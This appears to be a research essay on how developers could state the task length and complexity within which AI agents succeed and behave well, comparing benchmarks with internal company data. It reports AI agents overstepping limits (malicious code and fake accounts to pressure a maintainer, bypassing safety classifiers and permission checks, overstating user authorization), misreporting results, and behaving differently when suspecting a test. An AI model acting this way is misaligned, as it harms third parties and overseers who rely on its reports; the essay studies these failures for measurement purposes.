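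A single total has weaknesses as an axis. It gives an irreversible payment the same weight as a vaguely worded instruction, and two tasks can both score 5 without sharing any property. The individual answers would be more useful to somebody deciding whether to hand over a task. For instance, a developer could state that the tests behind a limit included no task in which a mistake would be irreversible. Users could then check, without a formula, whether their own task meets that condition.

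A way for the agent to check its own work, one of the properties on METR's list, probably matters more than most of the others. A software test returns a result in seconds and often points to the faulty line when it fails, whereas a change to a shop's prices may take weeks to show any effect, and what looks like an effect may have other causes. Feedback therefore varies in at least two measurable ways, in how long the agent waits for it and how often it is right.

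METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) drew a similar distinction after examining how agents work inside AI companies. Agents completed projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, as in rewriting an existing program or searching for security flaws. They were significantly weaker when the work called for strategic judgment, stealth or anticipating an opponent.

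Good feedback helps an agent during a task, and developers can also use it in training. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to a high score, so the method works best where a program can do the scoring. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It attributes this to AI companies having targeted those subjects, where automatic checking is easy, and warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work that is harder to check. It is therefore hard to say how much an agent gains from feedback during a task and how much from having trained on similar tasks. Even with a fast check, an agent could do badly on work that usually has slow feedback if it had not trained on similar tasks.

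### Judgment

For some work, the only check is the opinion of people who know the subject. Kinniment and colleagues included such work in METR's November 2026 update. In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs. Designing evaluations is part of METR's own work, so the scorers could tell whether they would use the designs.

*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, states that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also states that METR rated newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models from a year earlier. These statements are hard to reconcile unless the bar is somewhat lower than useful. Either way, models that complete week-long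 software projects were at best marginal at designing evaluations, though they were improving.

In a second test, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. This November test probably drew on the dataset that METR (2026) had used for the same purpose in September, when it evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes the dataset, which contains short argumentative texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and politics, along with critiques of those texts. People rated each critique from 0 to 1 on several criteria, including how central the part it attacks is to the argument and how strong the attack is. The idea is that people who disagree about free will can still largely agree on whether a particular objection is good.

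A model rates the same critiques, and its score is its average distance from the human ratings. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* gives the weights, where Δ is the gap between the model's rating and the person's:

loss = 0.5 |Δ overall| + 0.2 |Δ (centrality × strength)| + 0.1 |Δ clarity| + 0.1 |Δ correctness| + 0.05 |Δ dead weight| + 0.05 |Δ single issue|

Dead weight is the share of the critique that is beside the point, and the last item is whether the critique addresses only one issue. If the person found the critique unclear, only the clarity and overall ratings count.

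In one example, an argument tries to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline; all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true; so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. A critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". This objection is weak because the premise only reports what somebody believes. Three human raters scored its strength at 0, 0 and 0.1, while Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, gave it 0.9 for strength and 1 for correctness. Cooper rated it zero on both, so the model's errors add 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.28 to the loss, before counting any error in the overall rating.

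Rating a short critique takes a person about 5 to 15 minutes. Judged by length alone, this should be easy for any recent model, so it is some of the clearest evidence that a time limit measured on software tasks doesn't apply to judgment tasks. Cooper and colleagues also found that the models they tried usually didn't give better ratings when they reasoned at length before answering.

The test is a limited measure of judgment. Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques and everyone else rated far fewer, so a model's score largely reflects agreement with one careful person. Cooper and colleagues also warn that a model could score well by noticing style, because the long critiques they wrote are nearly always strong and those from language models are often weak. A developer could use the same approach for legal advice, for example, but the resulting limit would measure agreement with named experts,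 and the developer would have to report how often those experts agree with one another.

### Subject area

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) also estimates time horizons on nine benchmarks, covering areas such as mathematics contests, science questions, competitive programming, video, visual computer use, and driving. These estimates are rougher than those for METR's own suite because some benchmarks had no measured human times, and for some METR had only overall scores.

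Horizons grew exponentially in most of the areas, often doubling every two to six months. In software, mathematics and science questions, the best models of mid-2025 had 50% horizons of roughly one to several hours. Horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen and clicking were 40 to 100 times shorter. At that ratio, an agent that completes 100-minute programming tasks half the time would have the same success rate on only one to two and a half minutes of clicking through menus. These levels are long out of date, and the gap may have changed too, but METR still expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude.

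The study also found that length matters more in some subjects than in others. Models did much worse on hard programming-contest problems than on easy ones, but barely worse on questions about long videos than on questions about short ones, presumably because the answer often lies in one brief scene. Where success hardly changes with length, a time horizon means little, and a success rate for the whole subject would be more useful in an envelope statement.

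Subject area is easy to record, since a user normally knows whether a task is accounting or programming. But a subject label stands for a combination of other properties. Clicking through menus, for example, combines reading images with many small dependent steps. A developer can't know from the label alone what to expect from a task that falls between two subjects or belongs to a new one.

### Rating tasks on general scales

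A more ambitious approach replaces the labels with ratings of what a task demands. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) defines 18 scales for rating any question. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and modeling other people's minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two are how unusual the question is and its length, which the paper calls volume and bases on how long a competent person would take.

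Each scale runs from 0, meaning no demand, to 5 and above. A written rubric describes every level and gives examples. The researchers gave the rubric to a language model, GPT-4o, and asked it to rate each of about 16,000 questions from 20 existing benchmarks. They then compared a sample of its ratings with those of human raters.

The researchers then used the same scales to describe models. For logical reasoning, for example, they took the questions on which no other demand was higher than logical reasoning and plotted a model's success rate against the level required. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. This is the time-horizon method with demand level in place of human time, and it gives each model a number for each ability instead of a single number.

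Zhou and colleagues used all of a question's demand levels together to estimate the probability that a model would answer it correctly. For each of 15 models, they trained a random forest, which combines many simple decision trees, on questions the model had already attempted. The forests predicted success on new questions better than two methods that used the question's text instead of its demand levels. Their advantage was largest on kinds of task and whole benchmarks kept out of the training data. Predictions were less accurate on these unfamiliar questions, which are what most users face.

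Of the methods here, rating tasks with the rubrics comes closest to letting a developer predict which two-hour tasks an agent will fail. Anyone with the rubrics can rate a task before work begins, whereas Nguyen and Fithian's hidden difficulty can be estimated only after models have attempted the task. If one task is at level 2 on every scale and another reaches level 5 on logical reasoning, a model with a reasoning ability of 4 should do much better on the first, even if both take a person two hours.

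The method has not yet been shown to work on agents. Zhou and colleagues tested models on exam-like questions with a single answer, where nothing changes while the model works and no mistake is irreversible. Their 18 scales do not cover slow feedback or a tool that stops working halfway through a task. The demands of a long task may also change as it goes on, and a rating based only on the instructions would miss a difficulty that first appears in the third hour. A language model assigns the ratings, and it may misjudge tasks that are hard for language models.

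The ability levels mark a 50% success rate, so the predicted probabilities are more useful for setting a strict limit. A developer could have a program rate each incoming task and send the model only those with a predicted success rate of at least 95%, leaving the rest to people. The envelope would then be the tasks the program accepts, whatever their length. The developer would have to test whether the model succeeds on at least 95% of accepted tasks from real users.

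## Whether good conduct holds over long runs

Users can use a limit on task length to judge how long a task they can give an agent and still expect a correct result. They also need the agent to follow instructions, stay within its permissions and keep to safety rules while it works. An agent can finish its tasks and still fail to do these things, so good conduct would need a separate limit on task length.

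### Finishing a task and keeping to the rules

Wang and colleagues separate two ways of completing a task. Plain completion depends only on the final state, x_T, which has to meet the goal G. Policy-compliant completion also depends on every action a_t along the way, because each one has to belong to the set A of actions the agent has permission to take:

completion: G(x_T) is true

compliance: a_t ∈ A for every step t

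The agent must also follow any standing rules of the task throughout. A third acceptable ending is safe termination, in which the agent leaves the task unfinished but stops in a way its instructions allow, for instance by handing the problem to a person.

With invented figures, 100 runs might divide like this:

| | Kept to the rules | Broke a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Finished the task | 84 | 6 |
| Did not finish | 7 | 3 |

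The success rate is 90%, but only 84% of runs both finished and complied. Training the agent to finish more often could raise the success rate while lowering the share of runs that both finish and comply.

An agent can make a mistake at step 10, fix it at step 50 and still complete the task, because completion depends only on the final state. But an unauthorized payment at step 10 remains unauthorized whatever the agent does later. If each action independently has a probability v of breaking a rule, a run of T actions breaks no rules with probability (1 − v)^T. With v at one in 10,000, that is 95% for 500 actions and 61% for 5,000. Longer runs are therefore more likely to include a violation, even if the agent is just as careful at the end as at the start.

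In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found problems with the conduct of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 during a cybersecurity test. AISI had asked the agent to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the agent went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. In the most severe case that AISI (2026) describes, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm. A scoring program that checked only whether the agent had retrieved the data would not have detected any of this conduct.

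Milder lapses can also accompany very good results. METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had previously solved in METR's tests. But it occasionally misread nuanced instructions on the difficult tasks.

### Safeguards in long conversations

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) stated that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in common, short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training could degrade as a conversation grew. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that goes against the safeguards.

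This was an unusually direct admission, but OpenAI gave no number of messages and no failure rate, so users learned that longer conversations were worse but not when to stop. Conversation length also differs from the task length used in a time horizon. It is measured in messages or tokens, while a time horizon is based on how long a human takes to complete a task, and a conversation about someone's distress has no such completion time.

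The following week, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would route sensitive conversations to reasoning models. By October it had built a set of long conversations, based on real situations and chosen because models were likely to fail in them. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that OpenAI's latest models are over 95% reliable in longer conversations.

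That figure comes close to an envelope statement, but the text doesn't define success. If 95% of whole conversations were free of bad responses, one in 20 would fail. If the rate applied to single responses, only 36% of conversations with 20 critical responses would be free of bad ones. The standard is also somewhat uncertain, since the clinicians who rated responses for OpenAI agreed with one another in 71 to 77% of cases.

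OpenAI warns that error rates on such hard tests don't represent ordinary traffic, where models should do better. But OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That is 150,000 people for every 100 million users, so even a small failure rate would affect many of them.

In May 2026 OpenAI addressed a somewhat different problem. A request may look harmless until the model connects it with something the user wrote an hour or a week earlier. The company trained ChatGPT to make that connection and added safety summaries, short notes that carry relevant facts from one conversation to another for a limited time. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to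 others.

Nobody can turn these improvements into a length limit without the starting rates. A 50% relative improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60%, or from 60% to 90%. The work on separate conversations also complicates the idea of a length limit, because capping each conversation wouldn't help when the warning sign appeared in an earlier one.

### Erratic errors and systematic errors

What a developer can do about misconduct on long runs depends partly on whether it is erratic or systematic. A second attempt may avoid a random slip, but a model that consistently pursues the wrong aim will go wrong again. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured which kind of error dominates as models reason and act for longer. They split the error into two parts and defined incoherence as the share that comes from variance:

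error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance / error

Bias is the part of the error that stays the same across repeated runs, and variance is the part that changes. Incoherence is the variance divided by the error. If an agent passes a pass-or-fail software test with probability q, the error is 1 − q, the squared bias is (1 − q)² and the variance is q(1 − q), so the incoherence is q. This is the chance that the agent would pass the test on a fresh run after failing it once. It is 0 for a test the agent always fails and 90% for one it fails in one run out of ten.

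Hägele and colleagues usually took at least 30 samples per question from Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The questions included science and general knowledge, software repairs from SWE-bench, and safety questions such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. In every setting, incoherence was higher on questions where the models reasoned longer or took more actions.

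Harder questions also take more reasoning, so difficulty could have explained this. To check, they split the answers to each question at the median length. The longer half was substantially more incoherent, although the two halves were about equally accurate, so differences between questions can't be the whole explanation. This doesn't prove that length causes incoherence, because a model that gets confused may write more. Wang and colleagues similarly note that repeated failures can turn an agent's task of 20 operations into one of 80.

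Larger models didn't reliably make less erratic errors. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors were more systematic on easy questions but as erratic or more so on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. With o4-mini, averaging several answers reduced variance in proportion to the number averaged, as theory predicts. But Hägele and colleagues point out that this is impractical for an agent acting in the world, because it usually can't reset everything and try again.

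The researchers conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal. There are reasons to be cautious about applying this to conduct. Most of the questions tested whether the model answered correctly and gave it little reason to break a rule. The researchers also believe the goals in their tasks were well specified, and they expect systematic errors to dominate where training rewards the wrong thing. All the models date from 2025, and much more capable ones have replaced them. The balance between inconsistent and systematic errors also varies with the tasks. On METR's suite, repeated runs of the same task mostly ended the same way.

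The measure also compares whole runs, so it doesn't show whether the behavior within a run is disorganized. In AISI's test, 34 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs stayed within scope. If all 43 count as attempts at one task and any unsanctioned action counts as a failure, the incoherence is 79%, which makes the misconduct look mostly erratic. Yet creating fake accounts to support a malicious code submission takes a series of actions toward a single goal. A rerun would probably have avoided this, but that doesn't make the original run less harmful to the maintainer.

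### Long runs of simple work

Vending-Bench, a benchmark from early 2025, largely separates task length from difficulty. An agent runs a simulated vending-machine business, making simple decisions over a run that can exceed 20 million tokens. Wang and colleagues report that every model had runs that went off course because agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in loops. Newer models have long since outperformed those tested, so the result doesn't show where their limits are. It is still useful evidence that an agent can handle each decision and yet lose track of the business as a whole.

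These were failures of competence rather than rule-breaking, though an agent that forgets an order could presumably also forget an instruction. A more specific worry is goal drift, an agent's gradual move away from its original goal. Counting violations over whole runs can't detect drift, because a longer run gives more chances to break a rule even if the agent never changes. A tester would have to create equally tempting opportunities to break a rule early, midway and late in a run, then see whether the agent takes the late ones more often.

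One experiment by Hägele and colleagues bears on drift in a very simplified form. They trained small models to copy an optimizer, which moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function, and then had the models continue from their own earlier steps. Incoherence rose with each step. Larger models learned where to head faster than they learned to keep heading there, so their remaining error came increasingly from wandering rather than from aiming at the wrong point. The experiment is only a hint of how an office agent would drift, because such an agent has many more ways to go wrong, including some that nobody put in its training data.

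A conduct limit could count the changes an agent makes outside itself, especially those that nobody can reverse, because time may be the wrong measure of a run's length. The agent that renamed its chat account to "Alex Turner" took 98 actions over 22 minutes, but only the renaming and a message to the wrong person changed anything outside the agent. Wang and colleagues argue that those two changes are what matter. An eight-hour run that only reads files may be safer than a ten-minute run that sends 50 emails.

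### Rates that depend on what is counted

Developers already hold records that could show how a model's conduct changes with the length of a run. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) reports on monitoring of Claude Mythos 5.1 inside the company. The model sometimes worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, occasionally by overstating what the user had authorized. Very rarely, it launched other agents with permission checks disabled. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and in each one the model was trying to finish the user's task.

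A long run contains many completions. If each completion is one action and workarounds are spread evenly, a rate of 0.01% per completion would put at least one workaround in about 5% of 500-action runs. The share would be lower if workarounds cluster in a few runs. A user deciding whether to leave an agent alone all day needs to know what share of day-long runs contain a workaround.

The card has chapters on multi-turn conversations, internal monitoring and simulated audits, but no section that breaks down unwanted behavior by run length. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, goes through Anthropic's November card topic by topic, and run length isn't one of the topics there either. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes an assessment of cheating and overreach, which would both suit a breakdown by run length. A developer may not need new tests for this,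 because it could group the runs it already monitors by number of actions, then report violations per thousand actions and per run for each group.

Even then, the rate would depend heavily on which runs the developer counts. After Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four serious incidents among them, or about one in 120 million. All four happened in tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the open internet. Anthropic had first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access, and found three incidents, or about one in 47,000. In AISI's test of Mythos 5, the rate was nine runs in 43.

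These figures cover different models and different degrees of misconduct, so the differences between them are only approximate. But the rate rises steeply when the count includes only situations where the misconduct was possible. An envelope statement about conduct would therefore have to describe the agent's access and permissions in at least as much detail as the length of its tasks. Detection is also imperfect. Anthropic's first search missed the fourth incident because it overlooked a set of transcripts of runs with internet access.

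A single rate also gives a skipped formatting instruction the same weight as an attack on a stranger's software. A developer could set a separate limit for each level of severity, with very low limits for the worst violations. These low limits are the hardest to support. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one run in 1,000 contains a severe violation takes about 3,000 runs without one.

### Models that suspect a test

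Those clean runs are weaker evidence if the model behaves better because it suspects a test. Suppose a developer sees no violations in 1,000 runs, but in 960 of them the model considers that it might be in a test. With 95% confidence, all 1,000 runs would support a violation rate below 0.3%, while the 40 runs without any sign of suspicion would support only a rate below about 7%. The appropriate bound is probably between the two, because a model may suspect a test without changing what it does. It may also suspect a test without mentioning it, in which case even the 40 runs are doubtful.

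Anthropic has tried to find out how often a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behavior, by examining the model's internal workings as well as its words. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how an investigator reviews each audit transcript with tools for reading the model's internal state, and a judge then scores the link between awareness and behavior from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5.

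cheema, a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the model's behavior changed, in either direction or size. That is the number an envelope would need. If suspicion halved the violation rate, a developer could correct for it, but a count of affected choices doesn't permit any correction.

The same uncertainty makes improvements hard to interpret. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the follow-up to AISI's incident, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to better training or to the models' awareness of the test. Better training would justify a wider limit for the newer models, but if they behaved better because they were aware of the test, their conduct in real work could be little better than before.

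Monitoring real work avoids some of this problem but has its own difficulties. Monitors are typically AI models that review an agent's actions and written reasoning, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that let monitors catch misconduct are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

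Misconduct in a test still counts as evidence, even when the model appears to believe that nothing is real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) placed Mythos 5 in simulated copies of AISI's original test. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, and gave invalid justifications for this. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. A developer therefore can't dismiss a violation on the grounds that the model called the setting fake, or use the model's answers about proper conduct in place of a record of what it does.

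## Whether a limit measured on tests holds in real use

A stated limit on task length and complexity helps users only if the success rate measured on the test suite also holds for their own work. OpenAI and Google have both published figures on tasks their own staff delegate to agents, and the agents do much worse on these than benchmark results would suggest. Some of the difference comes from how the companies measured performance, but probably not all of it.

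### A different mix of tasks

A measured success rate is an average over whatever tasks the test contains. Suppose the tasks fall into several kinds. If an agent succeeds on a share p_i of the tasks of kind i, and that kind makes up a share w_i of the test, the measured rate is:

S_test = w_1 p_1 + w_2 p_2 + …

A workplace has its own shares, v_i, so its users get a different average:

S_use = v_1 p_1 + v_2 p_2 + …

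An agent that succeeds on 90% of clean tasks and 50% of messy ones would score 82% on a test suite where 80% of the tasks are clean. In an office where only 30% of the tasks are clean, its overall success rate would be 62%, even though its success rate on each kind of task is unchanged.

On a curve as steep as GPT-5's, a drop in success from 82% to 62% corresponds to making tasks about three and a half times as long. To get the published 82%, the office would therefore have to keep its tasks to less than a third of the stated length.

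If the developer published the 90% for clean tasks and the 50% for messy ones separately, the office could count its own clean and messy tasks and calculate the 62% itself. That figure is right only if the agent does as well on the office's messy tasks as on the suite's. If it completes 40% of them instead of 50%, the office's rate is 55%. Reweighting also can't help with a kind of task that the suite lacks. No task in METR's first suite scored above 8 out of 16 for messiness, so its results can't give a success rate for a task that would score 12.

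### What OpenAI and Google found in their own work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published on November 18, measures how coding agents are changing the company's research. It includes estimates of how often agents completed delegated tasks without human intervention, which EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports as follows:

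| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied widely with the kind of work. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded unaided on an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

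An earlier report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), explains how the company made estimates of this kind in September. An AI agent classified researchers' sessions with coding agents. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a human would have taken and counted only those whose outcome the classifier could establish. It also left out data points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. The November comparison used an updated method, so some of these details may have changed.

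Leaving out tasks with unclear outcomes can distort the reported success rate. If 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are unclear, the reported rate is 50%, but the true rate could be from 40% to 60%. The unclear cases may well include many of the messier tasks, because those lack a clear test of success.

The task lengths are also rough estimates. METR found that only about 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. If OpenAI's estimates are about as accurate, a task estimated at three hours might take 45 minutes or 12 hours. Each of OpenAI's bands spans only a factor of two, so each would contain many tasks that belong in other bands, making the success rates of neighboring bands look more alike than they are.

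Researchers' choices about what to delegate also affect the overall success rate. Suppose they gave agents only monitoring tasks and inference code, with success rates fixed at 79% and 25%. If a fifth of the tasks were monitoring, the overall rate would be 36%. If researchers learned to delegate more monitoring, so that it made up two fifths, the rate would rise to 47% without any change in the agents. OpenAI cautioned that changes in delegation may account for part of the improvement since March.

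The figures could also understate how much the agents improved. In September, OpenAI found that researchers were increasingly delegating higher-level and longer tasks, and the tasks within each band may have become harder too. In any case, the 46% success rate covers only the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers thought worth giving to an agent, not all tasks of that length in the company.

In its October report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research and development. Some components of the work were becoming automated, but humans remained involved. The ratios that Ramez Naam, a technology writer, calculated from Google's data on internal use imply a time horizon of about nine minutes at 80% success.

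According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. Anthropic weights the tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. The 26% is a share of the company's work, so comparing it with OpenAI's 46% doesn't show which agent is more reliable.

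### A thirtyfold gap at 80% success

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data like these contradict the best-known charts of AI progress. Benchmarks need tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, which favors well-defined work over messy work. Naam compares the horizons found inside OpenAI and Google with those that METR's trend implies for the same models. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizon is 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's.

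Naam reconstructed those benchmark-based horizons by converting each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, into an equivalent METR horizon. METR didn't measure them. A second comparison uses a reconstructed horizon of 26.7 hours for the whole frontier on September 1. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. If the thirtyfold comparison uses the same 12 minutes, the reconstructed horizon for OpenAI's own models would be about 6.6 hours.

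METR's logistic formula offers a rough check on the 12 minutes. The midpoints of OpenAI's two bands, on a scale of multiples, are about 2 hours 50 minutes and 5 hours 40 minutes. Drawing a logistic curve through the success rates at those two points gives these horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

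The October figure of 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12, so Naam's internal horizon for OpenAI looks about right. The table also fits Naam's claim that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts. In the table, it hardly grew between March and October. But the 50% horizon more than doubled over the same months, so progress looks much slower at 80% than at 50%. The gap between the reconstructed and internal horizons also looks wider at 80%. METR's 50% horizons are usually four to six times as long as its 80% horizons, so the reconstructed 50% horizon would be roughly 26 to 40 hours. That is 12 to 18 times the internal figure, compared with 33 times at 80%.

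An 80% horizon calculated this way is also very sensitive to small changes in the data, because the calculation extends a curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. If agents had done slightly worse in October, completing 33% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have come out at 24 minutes instead of 16. The ratio of 33 is therefore also very sensitive, although OpenAI may have data on shorter tasks that would allow a more precise curve.

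One of the three objections Naam responds to is that the ECI may be a poor basis for reconstructing horizons, because it averages over subjects in which models differ. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives an example. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on the overall index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164, but on software engineering alone Astra scores 164 and Fable 167. A horizon reconstructed from the overall index would put Astra ahead on METR's software tasks, although the software benchmarks suggest that it would come second. This makes the reconstruction unreliable for any one model, though it seems unlikely to explain most of a thirtyfold gap.

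Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead, so that data from OpenAI and Google understate what the best agents can do at work. This could affect the ratios of 133 and 177, which come from comparisons with the whole frontier. It matters much less for the ratios of 33 and 41, which match each company's models with their own reconstructed horizons. Naam complains that Anthropic hasn't released data as detailed as OpenAI's, so outsiders can't check whether its agents do better on delegated work.

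The remaining objection is that some delegated tasks may be impossible. Benchmark designers try to remove tasks that nobody could complete, but a researcher may ask an agent to fix a problem whose cause lies in a system it can't reach, or to find an effect that doesn't exist. If 15% of delegated tasks were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% were impossible, no agent could have an 80% horizon, however capable. Removing an assumed 15% of impossible tasks from both of OpenAI's October bands raises the 80% horizon from 16 to 33 minutes. This correction is large, but it explains only a factor of two in the 33-fold gap.

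How each side measures human time could matter more. METR times people who are new to a project, and in its small comparison they took 5 to 18 times as long as the project's own maintainers. OpenAI's estimates may instead describe how long one of its own researchers would need. If so, Naam's 12 minutes would be roughly 1 to 3.5 hours on METR's scale, and the gap would shrink from 33 times to about 2 to 7 times. Some delegated tasks would also be new to the researcher, so the correction is probably smaller for many of them.

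Naam is therefore probably right that agents do worse on delegated work than their benchmark results suggest, but the factor of 33 also reflects several other differences. Dividing a benchmark horizon by 33 therefore doesn't give a sound limit for real use. The horizon from internal work is still the safer guide for users whose requests resemble those of OpenAI's researchers, because that work included vague instructions and impossible tasks.

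An error of this size would matter less to forecasters. Kwa and colleagues forecast that agents would complete tasks that take days or weeks within a decade, and argued that this would hold even if their measurements were off by a factor of ten. If horizons double every 110 days, a thirtyfold error delays the predicted date by about 18 months. This assumes that horizons grow as fast in real work as on benchmarks, which Naam also disputes.

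### The automated research intern

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But in OpenAI's November figures, agents completed only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help.

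The announcement and the November figures are compatible because only the announcement allows for human direction. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. If that were still true in October, an unaided success rate of 35% would imply that agents succeeded on more than 70% of those tasks when researchers could step in. The actual rate may be lower, because agents probably needed less help by then.

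The definition also leaves out a success rate, so an agent "can" carry out three-day tasks whether it completes one in ten or nine in ten. The claim also covers only "well-defined" tasks, and much of a researcher's work is deciding what the task should be. In the November report, researchers still criticized the agents' judgment, according to The Rundown AI.

An envelope statement should treat human help as part of the setup. A developer could publish one success rate for unaided runs and another for runs in which a person may intervene, along with how often people intervened and how much of their time it took. An agent that completes a four-hour task with two quick corrections is useful to someone at a desk, but it may fail the same task overnight, when no one is there to correct it.

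### When people judge the result

Agents pass tests more often than they produce acceptable work. Chen and colleagues report that a substantial share of the successes on SWE-bench, a benchmark of faults from open-source projects, comes from weak tests or from solutions that leaked into the training data rather than from real repairs.

In August 2025, METR published results from an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from open-source projects. The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of the code that METR reviewed was ready to merge as it stood. In a larger study in March 2026, METR asked maintainers of three projects to review AI-written code for SWE-bench Verified. They would have rejected about half of the code that passed the benchmark's tests. That estimate accounts for inconsistency in the maintainers' judgments, which METR checked by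 having them review human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted.

The code came from models of 2024 and 2025, and newer models may well write code that maintainers like better. The agents also could not respond to a reviewer's comments, as a human contributor would. But with any model, if an agent passes the tests on 80% of tasks and reviewers accept half of the code that passes, the success rate is 40% for a project that merges only acceptable code. Documentation that gives an 80% success rate should therefore specify whether a program or a person judged success.

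Epoch AI, a research group, has tested models on its own staff's work. Its researcher Anson Ho ran a personal trial in February, and Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, expanded it into a set of regular staff tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools, and Epoch graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. The leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the items in the grading rubrics on average.

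A score of 65% here does not mean that the agent succeeded on 65% of tasks. Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would have rejected all of these pieces of work, or sent them back for revision, if a person had submitted them. If a task had ten rubric items and an agent met each one independently 65% of the time, it would meet all ten on about one task in 75. Real items aren't independent, and some are easier than others, but an agent can meet most of the requirements on nearly every task and still produce almost nothing that an employer would accept without revision.

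Some of the failures would have been hard to notice. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was evaluating too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities, which someone who read only the write-up might have believed.

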